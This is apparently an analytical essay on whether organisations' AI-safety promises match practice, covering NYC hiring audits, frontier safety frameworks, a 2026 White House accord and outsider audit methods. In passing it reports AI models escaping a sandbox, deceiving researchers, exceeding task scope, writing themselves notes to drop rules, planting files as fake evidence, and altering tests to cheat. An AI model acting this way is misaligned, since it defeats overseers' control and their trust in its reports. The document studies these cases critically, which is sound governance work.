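The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The city relied on complaints to discover breaches, but 75 per cent of the auditors' calls to its hotline about hiring tools never reached the right department. DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers on compliance, so it benefits if they expect tougher enforcement, but they have some reason to expect it because the department has agreed to most of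 the comptroller's recommendations.

The comptroller's findings suggest that even companies that appeared to comply with the law often did so incorrectly. They don't show how many of the employers that published nothing were breaking the law, because the 32 companies had all published something. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered them, much as some federal agencies relabelled their AI systems as not high-impact.

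### Did anyone get fairer treatment?

The surveys and interviews give good reason to think that policy-practice decoupling happens in companies that use AI, and that it doesn't require bad faith. They can't show how common it is, because Ahmed and Jia measured published words, Blasco-Arcas and Lee rely on other people's surveys, and the interviewees were not a random sample. There is even less evidence about outcomes, such as whether companies that have a policy and follow it treat job applicants more fairly.

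New York's audits look like an exception, since they contain results for real groups of people. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Just over half contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the nine low ratios out of 386 in the earlier study, because one audit can contain many ratios and their collection was larger and later.

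However, many of the audits are poor evidence of how an employer treats applicants. The law allows employers that use the same tool to pool their data, so an employer may publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data instead of real hiring records, and in at least one case the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random-number generator.

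Missing information is a more common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose that, in the example above, another 20 women applied without stating their sex. If the tool rejected them all, it would have advanced 40 of 120 women, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If it advanced them all, it would have advanced 60 of 120, and the ratio would rise to 1. An audit could therefore publish a ratio of 0.8 when the true disparity was serious or when there was none.

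Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing information. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to have all belonged to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the share that could have been below 0.8 fell to 28 per cent. This seems a clear case of means-ends decoupling, because an employer can publish an audit every year, as the law requires, and still not know whether its hiring is fair.

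Outside investigators have occasionally looked at outcomes directly. Meta had changed its practice by restricting how advertisers could target job ads on Facebook, but in October 2025 the French rights ombudsman found that Facebook's own delivery system still discriminated by sex. It showed ads for mechanics almost only to men and ads for preschool teachers almost only to women. A Dutch human rights body had reached the same conclusion four months earlier. As Blasco-Arcas and Lee point out, Meta had restricted the advertisers' choices, while the discrimination came from a different part of the system.

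To find out whether New York's law reduced discrimination, researchers would need complete records from the same employers over several years, and information on what replaced the software when an employer stopped using it. Wright and colleagues note that if fewer employers use hiring algorithms, algorithmic bias will fall, but applicants may face equally biased human recruiters, whose impact ratios no law requires employers to publish.

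## Do the developers of the strongest models match their words with practice?

Frontier developers build their own models, while New York's employers mostly use hiring software that others built. The developers have also talked about safety far more publicly, and since 2023 many have made overlapping promises to governments. Researchers can compare those promises with what the companies disclose and how their models behave in tests.

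### How the safety frameworks came to look alike

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first promises came about. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included red-teaming their models, guarding them against theft and reporting publicly on what the models could do. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. No law obliged them to sign, but the White House said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities and take "decisive action" to keep Americans safe. In DiMaggio and Powell's terms, this was mild coercive pressure. Imitation may have played a part in the later rounds, since a company that stayed off the list might have looked careless.

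A frontier safety framework is a company's written protocol for testing whether a model has become dangerous and deciding what to do if it has. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea, and a developer piloted the first framework in September 2023. The pressure on developers at this stage was mainly normative, because specialists were working out what a careful developer ought to do.

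In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish safety protocols. When METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) appeared that August, only three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had detailed ones. According to the updated version (METR, 2025), four more companies had joined the agreement by December 2025, and 12 had published policies. Governments had again asked for these documents, but imitation probably shaped them, since companies writing their first policy had three examples to follow. For example, DeepMind's policy has "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon's has "Critical Capability Thresholds". Strong coercion came last, through laws such as a California act that requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

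Eight signatories of the Seoul agreement are not among the 12. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six had published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

Most of the policies rely on capability thresholds. OpenAI's, for example, has a "High" level in biology, which a model reaches if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI commits to not releasing such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. The table shows METR's count of the policies that include capability thresholds and each of eight other elements.

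| Element | Policies that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Oversight of how the company follows the policy | 12 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the model's weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

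All 12 companies have a plan for changing their policy, but only eight say when they would stop developing a model. The clauses that could burden a company most are among the less common ones, roughly as Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict. Only six policies contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42.

The shared format also hides differences in substance. Cohere's framework deals with malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, whereas a reader who knew only that it was a "frontier" framework might expect it to deal mainly with catastrophes. The wording varies in strength too. OpenAI writes "we do not deploy" about models that reach a threshold without adequate safeguards, while xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Some omissions are reasonable, because a developer whose models are well behind the best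 has less need for a rule about halting work.

METR's comparison somewhat exaggerates the similarity, because METR was looking for common elements. It also records only whether each of the nine clauses is present, not whether the company follows it.

### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues tried to measure what companies had done about the 2023 commitments. They used the original wording to divide the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which they applied to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point on an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had met it. For the promise to empower trust and safety teams, for example, the company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

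The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, ahead of Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta both scored 67, Nvidia scored 50, and Apple, which had signed last, scored 13.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was about 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9 per cent, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit 17.) This is a serious gap if it reflects practice, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. The next-lowest average was 34 per cent, for rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities. Secrecy can't easily explain this low score, since a company that offers rewards wants people to know about them.

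The highest average, 92 per cent, is misleading. It concerns methods of marking AI-generated audio and images, and Wang and colleagues gave full credit to companies that made no audio or image models. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 per cent.

Scores on individual indicators show more clearly which promises companies found easy to keep. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. All 16 also belonged to a forum for sharing information, because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but Wang and colleagues found only seven in a forum that shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the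 technology.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, against 45 for those that signed in September. This resembles the finding that late adopters of management techniques tend to adopt them superficially, but a simpler explanation is that size and closeness to the frontier may matter more than the date of signing. Six of the seven early signatories were large AI developers that also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the forum and scored 37 per cent, about the same as many of the later signatories, though one company is limited evidence. Some commitments were also a poor fit for the later group, since several of those companies hardly develop models of their own.

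The scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept several of the others and still scored zero on them. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security systems, but at least one company met each indicator on weight security, so some disclosure was evidently possible. The rubric could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

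The promises were hard to interpret. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 76 per cent of them before discussing the rest. Random guessing would have produced agreement on about half, since the scores were yes-or-no and averaged near one half. Wang and colleagues blame vague wording for much of the disagreement. If two careful readers with the same rubric differ on one judgement in four, a company can easily persuade itself that it has complied.

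The study also has no baseline. The companies might have red-teamed their models and reported the models' capabilities even without promising the White House anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, saying what they did to meet each one and whether the commitment changed what they did.

### A "morally binding" accord

The next American agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), came on 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023,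 are not among the six companies.

The companies agreed to set up internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give the staff in charge enough power to act, bring in an independent external auditor, and have a board committee review the reports. The stated aims of the controls include preventing models from hacking into systems. "Alignment" here refers to how a model behaves, so the word still had much of its engineering meaning when it reached the White House.

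The auditor's job is less clear. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the auditor would assess whether the controls were working, but The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the auditor would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. These could be very different audits. An auditor who checked only the controls could miss means-ends decoupling, for example if staff reviewed every alert but the model deceived users without triggering any.

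The companies face no stated penalty for breaking the accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson called its contents "commitments that are voluntary" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump called it "morally binding" and argued that the companies would police each other because their businesses were at stake. A developer has a commercial reason to avoid a scandal, and perhaps to expose a rival's. But rivals can't see inside each other's laboratories, and Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that the race between developers was driving unsafe decisions.

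The pressure was again coercive, and more immediate than in 2023. Midterm elections were five weeks away, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. The accord says its steps might one day become law. But the Associated Press pointed out that the companies already took some of these steps in some form or had promised them before. All six companies had published a framework by December 2025, and METR had found provisions on oversight in every one.

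The government followed up on 4 October, when Trump announced that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). By the middle of the month, the force had adopted a charter and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

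On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed dates for the accord's commitments, which previously had none. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on the board committee is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House wording, under which each company only "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January.

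The deadlines are an improvement on the 2023 commitments because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. In early December none of them had passed, so nobody could yet judge compliance. Some of the tasks are also easy to complete in name only. These companies already employ safety staff, so one of them could meet the first deadline by renaming an existing team. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

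The accord also does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An auditor might agree to examine only a few minor risks, or might have helped to design the controls it was examining. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule that auditors need accreditation, but the accord does lack these definitions.

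Consultants were also writing about the accord within about five weeks. In early November the accounting and consulting firm EY published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). Only six companies had signed, so most directors who read it would have sat on the boards of companies with no duties under the accord. PwC had marketed responsible AI to company boards in much the same way in 2017.

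### What OpenAI gave up, and whom it dismissed

Some evidence of practice is hard to fake. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (an isolated environment for testing). The company's own account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, mentions a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reports early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

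OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so in this case the company acted broadly in line with its written policy. The new monitoring also adds a continuing computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

But OpenAI also began rewriting the framework just as it started to restrict what the company could do. A company that has just learned how its models escape has good reason to revise its rules, but it also has a motive to loosen them. A reader would have to compare the two versions clause by clause to tell whether OpenAI had loosened the rules. Despite the pause in training, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, only weeks later.

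OpenAI then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which had tried to deceive researchers and exceed the scope of its tasks. Gangwar reported that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and that it was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers would pay for persistence, so OpenAI was holding back a more valuable product because of a fault closely connected with its main attraction.

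OpenAI may have gone further than its published policy required. METR's December 2025 comparison lists three kinds of threat in OpenAI's framework: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The list doesn't include a model deceiving its developers. Unless the rewritten framework added that threat, OpenAI seems to have withheld the model under a standard it hadn't published beforehand.

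The decision looks less costly in hindsight, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and so may have lost only weeks of sales. The announcement also came the day before AI executives met Trump to discuss safety, when a show of restraint was especially useful. The test results are still real, but these facts limit how much one can infer about what OpenAI would do if a delay threatened to last a year. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases. According to the paper, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment when the public does.

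OpenAI's treatment of its staff is harder to interpret. On 9 October, 11 days after it withheld the model, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

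An outsider can't decide between these accounts without seeing the messages and the policies, and both could be partly right. A company needs rules on confidential information, particularly when its models can break into computer networks, and three employees may have broken them. Colleagues who watched them leave might still decide to tell METR less. That would matter a good deal for the accord, because an external auditor depends on employees willing to explain what the official documents leave out. Dave, the ethics employee who left his company because he feared he had no protection, had anticipated this kind of trouble.

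Other evidence also points to a gap inside OpenAI. Duball cites a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face incident, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. OpenAI scored highest in Wang and colleagues' study, missing only five of the 30 indicators, but one of those five was empowering its trust and safety teams. That score is based on documents from 2024 and earlier, so it doesn't show how OpenAI treated its staff in 2026. The company's overall record is mixed. It has delayed products at some expense after its own tests went badly, but it has also given some of the people who run such tests reason to doubt that they can speak freely.

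### Similar policies, very different models

In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how different developers' models behave on the same tests. Among other things, it measures how often AI agents cheat on their tasks across 25 scenarios. An agent might cheat by altering a test so that a faulty program passes.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
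|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All four developers have published frontier safety frameworks and signed the September accord, but one developer's agent cheats more than 60 times as often as another's. That difference would be hard to guess from the documents alone.

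The smaller differences may mean little. If Gray Swan ran each scenario equally often, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent. A single scenario could therefore explain the whole gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Grok's result, which would require cheating in at least 13 of the 25. Gray Swan also sells security services, so it benefits when companies worry about their agents. And a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use.

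Differences in policy may not explain why OpenAI's rate is low and xAI's is high. The framework that xAI had published by December 2025 was among the thinner ones, with no conditions for halting development and no commitment to test for full capability. But Google's two models are almost 55 percentage points apart under the same company policy, so something other than the published framework must explain that difference. The models belong to different generations, and Google may have trained them differently or spent more effort on one than on the other.

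The content of the policies doesn't fit the ranking either. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind's framework covered misalignment and xAI's covered loss of control, the categories closest to an agent that cheats. Anthropic's and OpenAI's listed neither as a main threat, and their models cheated least. The low rates are probably due more to training and testing that the frameworks barely describe. To find out whether a policy made any difference, researchers would need to know what a developer changed because of it and test models from before and after the change in the same scenarios.

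## How can an outsider tell real practice from symbolic adoption?

Gray Swan could compare the developers' agents because it could run them. Most outsiders have less evidence. A customer, investor or job applicant may have only a web page and an annual report to judge whether a company has adopted a safety word together with the practice it names (substantive adoption) or without changing what it does to match (symbolic adoption). A few questions help if the outsider works out beforehand which answers would be hard to give without following the practice.

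### A procedure

1. Turn the word into a claim that could be false.
2. Establish who must act on the claim, and by when.
3. Ask for evidence at each of the four levels: the word, the written policy, the daily practice and the outcome.
4. Give most weight to evidence that a merely symbolic adopter would find costly to produce.

An outsider can start with a testable claim. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) urge AI developers to go beyond principles, which outsiders can rarely compare with conduct, and make "verifiable claims", which are falsifiable statements that evidence can show to be more or less likely. They point out that airline passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the laws, technology and institutions around flying, not because of its publicity about safety. They also concede that some important claims can't be verified at all.

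The claim "Our chatbot has guardrails" can hardly be false, because under IBM's definition a page of rules on the intranet is enough to make it true. The invented bank could instead claim that a filter has screened every answer from its savings chatbot since 1 March, and that the head of customer service has tested the filter each month on 500 questions from real customers. A single unscreened answer in the logs or a missing monthly test would refute this claim. An outsider would also know to ask the head of customer service about any missing test.

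The announcement itself is evidence that the bank has adopted the word. The document that sets out which errors the bank will tolerate is evidence of a policy. For evidence of practice, an outsider should ask for records that staff made at the time, such as the June test results, because anyone can write a good description of a process afterwards. To show the outcome, the bank would need to know how many customers lost money by following the chatbot's advice. Few outsiders will get all of this, but it is useful for them to know which of the four they lack evidence for.

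The preference for evidence that is hard to fake comes from the economics of signalling. In 1973 Michael Spence analysed how employers, who can't observe an applicant's ability directly, might learn about it from a degree. If able people find the degree easier to get, it distinguishes them from the others, even if the course taught them nothing useful. Evidence of real practice should likewise be easier to produce for companies that do the work than for those that don't. An advertising campaign about responsible AI costs a sincere company as much as an insincere one, so an outsider can learn very little from even a lavish campaign. A bank that ran the June test can easily produce the results, whereas a bank that didn't would have to forge them.

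Some of the best evidence comes from companies that weren't trying to send a signal. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) criticises earlier work for considering mainly stated commitments, and points to the "natural" signals that organisations give off in their ordinary work. A job advertisement for someone to test a bank's chatbot is probably one of these, because the bank mainly wants to fill the post.

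### How much should one sign count?

Suppose that of 400 companies that use the vocabulary, 100 have also adopted the practice (substantive adopters) and 300 have not (symbolic adopters). The table shows how three signs would change the chance that a company is a substantive adopter, starting from 25 per cent. All the numbers are invented.

| Sign | Substantive adopters that have it, out of 100 | Symbolic adopters that have it, out of 300 | Chance if the sign is present | Chance if it is absent |
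|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published principles | 95 | 270 | 26% | 14% |
| A documented cancelled launch | 30 | 9 | 77% | 19% |
| Can name, when asked, who may stop a launch | 90 | 120 | 43% | 5% |

Published principles barely help an outsider tell substantive adopters from symbolic ones. Of the 365 companies that have published principles, only 95 (26 per cent) are substantive adopters. Cancelled launches are much rarer in both groups, but 30 of the 39 companies that have cancelled one (77 per cent) are substantive adopters.

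The same calculation works for any sign. An outsider starts with odds of 1 to 3 and multiplies them by the ratio between the two rates. For a cancelled launch, that ratio is 30 per cent divided by 3 per cent, or ten, so the new odds are 10 to 3, which is again 77 per cent. For published principles, the ratio is 95 to 90, so the odds hardly change.

The lack of a cancelled launch is weak evidence of symbolic adoption. It lowers the chance that a company is a substantive adopter only from 25 to 19 per cent, because 70 of the substantive adopters have never cancelled a launch either. A journalist who treated every company without a cancelled launch as a fraud would be wrong about those 70.

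A question that any substantive adopter could answer easily, such as who may stop a launch, is more useful for ruling out real practice than for confirming it. Many symbolic adopters can also name someone, so a good answer raises the chance that the practice is real only to 43 per cent. But a company that can't name anyone is probably not doing much, and the chance drops to 5 per cent. Signs that are rare and hard to produce are better for confirming that a practice exists.

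Multiplying the ratios for several signs together overstates the evidence when the signs overlap. A company that has cancelled a launch must already have had someone with the power to do it, so a named person adds almost nothing, and the estimate should stay near 77 per cent rather than rise to the 88 per cent that multiplying would give. The same caution applies to a glossy report and a conference talk that came from one press office.

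Nobody has measured these rates for real companies, and the result depends heavily on the guess about symbolic adopters. If 10 per cent of them could document a cancelled launch, rather than 3 per cent, that evidence would raise the chance that a company's practice is real to only 50 per cent.

### Money, staff and the power to say no

Spending on testers and reviewers is a fairly good sign of real practice, particularly if the company kept it through the last round of cuts. An outsider can sometimes calculate whether the staffing is enough for what the company claims to do. The filter in the earlier example raised 10,940 flags a day. If a company with that filter says that people review every flag, but it employs two reviewers who each work eight hours a day, they have about five seconds per flag.

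Budgets mislead when companies give existing staff new titles, as American agencies often did with their chief AI officers. A large team may also spend its time writing reports. A small budget isn't proof of neglect either, because a bank that buys well-tested filters from a vendor may need only a few people to run them.

Authority is harder to fake than a budget, so an outsider can ask who may stop a launch, whether the executive in charge of the product can overrule that person, and what happened to the last 20 proposals. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics-washing as the use of ethics as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". A binding principle should at some point have prevented something the company wanted to do. A refusal is the strongest evidence when the product would have earned money, as with the model that OpenAI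 withheld in September 2026.

A company might also drop a product that was failing anyway and credit its ethics board. Knowing whether the company had already announced the product or taken orders for it helps an outsider judge that claim. A board may also have no refusals on record because reviewers see proposals early, and engineers fix the problems or give up the idea before a vote. An outsider should therefore ask about changes as well as refusals.

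### What an outside audit can establish

"Independently audited" can describe very different amounts of scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most capable models.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, plus an organisation chart and written statements from the company |
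| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions, and interviews with staff in several departments |
| 3. High | Several years | The internals of every model, with authority to examine any area of concern |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Enough of the company's systems, hardware and governance to detect active deception |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered limited assurance the highest level of current practice and thought the two highest levels they defined weren't yet feasible. Audits at the two lower levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. When a developer has passed an outside audit, readers should therefore assume that the auditor accepted much of the developer's information without verifying it, unless the report shows otherwise.

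Researchers disagree somewhat about how much access auditors need. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only send the system questions and look at its answers. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can examine a model's internals can attack it more effectively, and that company documents help them choose what to test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and argues that it has advantages. An auditor can ask an AI system the same question many times, which would be much harder with a company's human recruiters, and the answers reflect how the system would really behave.

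That last advantage depends on the auditor testing the same system that customers use. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the audit, making an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. An accurate audit of one system can also give a false picture of the whole company. The invented bank might submit its savings chatbot, which has excellent filters, and leave out its mortgage chatbot, which has none. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their access and methods, and an outsider should also ask which systems the audit left out.

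An outsider can also ask who chose and paid the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Some of the best evidence comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experiment, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors sometimes rechecked their readings. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

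An AI auditor has more room for judgement than someone reading a pollution meter, which probably makes the problem worse. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that companies be prevented from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more auditing, but the Gujarat results support their concern about who pays the auditor.

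### Failures, outcomes and exemptions

A company that publishes its own failures gives rivals, journalists and sometimes lawyers material to use against it. It also shows that it looked for those failures, since a company that never tests its systems has no detailed failures to publish. According to Hunter, OpenAI disclosed six episodes of misbehaviour by its models in 2026. In one, a research model wrote itself a note to stop following the rules. In another, a model put files on the internet so that it could later cite them as evidence. OpenAI could hardly have described these episodes without monitoring its models.

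But companies choose which failures to publish. They may pick minor ones, or wait until a reporter already has the story, and a frightening anecdote about a powerful model can work as advertising. An increase in published failures may also mean that a company has become better at finding them. Silence is ambiguous too, because a company may have had no failures or may not have found them, and sometimes silence is a form of misrepresentation. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) counts omission as a type of "AI washing", which means exaggerating or misdescribing one's use of AI, and gives the example of a company that doesn't disclose that people check the system's output by hand.

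Measured outcomes come closest to what customers care about, but they can mislead. Complaints may rise when a bank adds a complaint button and fall when it hides the button, even if the chatbot's advice stays the same. Rare harms are even harder to measure. If an unfiltered chatbot seriously harms one customer in every 10,000 conversations, a bank with 5,000 conversations a year has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no harm that year, and could truthfully report none. Outsiders therefore need to know the number of conversations behind an outcome figure and, if possible, how it compares with the period before the safeguard.

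Compliance rates can also be misleading, because some American agencies took systems out of the rules by relabelling them. An outsider should ask for a list of exempt systems, with the date and reason for each exemption. A cluster of exemptions just before a deadline is more worrying if the organisation doesn't openly explain it.

Another good sign is that a company continues a practice after it stops using the word for it. If a company takes "responsible AI" off its website but keeps the review meetings and the budget, it presumably wasn't holding the meetings for appearances. However, a customer choosing a bank today can't wait several years for the vocabulary to change. A practice may also survive out of habit, after everyone has forgotten why it began.

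### One sentence from ICICI Bank

Hunter quotes a sentence from a filing that ICICI Bank, a large Indian bank whose shares also trade in New York, made to the American stock-market regulator on 22 September 2026. In it, the bank stated that it had "implemented a comprehensive framework of guardrails" and named four parts of the framework.

ICICI's sentence is easier to test than some others that Hunter found. It is a claim about the bank itself, in the past tense, so the framework should already exist and the bank should already have records of it. Appian, a software company, wrote that AI needs "defined guardrails that eliminate errors and hallucinations". That is a remark about AI in general, and few engineers would promise to meet that standard. Immuneering, a biotechnology company, warned investors of adverse effects if it failed to "effectively implement guardrails", which doesn't commit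 the company to having any.

| ICICI's phrase | What the bank is claiming | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| "ringfenced areas for AI usage" | It has decided where staff may use AI | Which areas are they, and what has the bank refused to allow outside them? |
| "human-in-the-loop oversight" | People review at least some AI output | Which decisions do they review, how many a day, and how often do they disagree with the system? |
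| "stringent data access controls" | It limits the data that AI systems or their users can reach | Who tests the limits, and when did a test last find a hole? |
| "effective model governance protocols" | It has procedures for approving and checking models | By what measure are they effective, and which models has the bank rejected or withdrawn? |

The claim about ringfencing is plausible, since Business Standard's *Indian banks bet on AI but hold back on scale* (2026) reports that Indian banks' use of AI drops sharply for high-consequence decisions. But a bank that deliberately keeps AI out of lending decisions looks much the same from outside as one that hasn't yet started using it there. A record that someone proposed such a use and was refused would distinguish the two.

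ICICI's sentence doesn't name anyone who has to act, but the bank's other documents help. In its directors' report for the year to March 2026, ICICI Bank (2026) says that the board's Risk Committee reviews the model risk policy and that a model validation group works independently of the business units. ICICI Bank's *Outcome of the 32nd Annual General Meeting* (2026) lists Rohit Bhasin as chair of the Risk Committee, B. Sriram as chair of the information technology strategy committee, and S. Madhavan as chair of the Audit Committee. The managing director answered shareholders' questions at that meeting, so a shareholder could ask about guardrails at the next one.

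ICICI Bank's *Risk governance framework*, a page on its website, says that compliance staff have unrestricted access to information inside the bank when they assess whether it follows regulatory guidelines. They report to the Audit Committee. The bank has also had a Chief Data Officer since its 2023 financial year, and that officer would be a sensible person to ask about data access.

This is good evidence at the policy level that the bank has people who could check its guardrails. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* describes a company that publishes an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it, and ICICI is not such a company. However, the directors' report describes the Risk Committee's duties in terms of models in general. Banks have long used statistical models to predict which borrowers will default, and a chatbot from an outside supplier may or may not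 go through the same validation. If I could ask the bank only one question, I would ask whether such a chatbot does, because a bank with a working process could answer in a sentence.

The Reserve Bank of India, which regulates ICICI, may have influenced ICICI's wording. One of its committees used the word "guardrails" in an August 2025 report on responsible AI in finance. Mondaq's *Balancing innovation and risk* lists AI incident reporting, audit frameworks and public disclosures among the report's 26 recommendations. The central bank went further in June 2026 with draft rules. According to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), these would require banks to have strong human oversight of all AI-driven decisions, to be able to shut down any model immediately if it produced harmful or wrong outputs, and to review each model's risk tier at least once a year. Draft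 rules aren't binding, but an outsider could also ask ICICI when it last practised shutting a model down and which models are in the highest risk tier.

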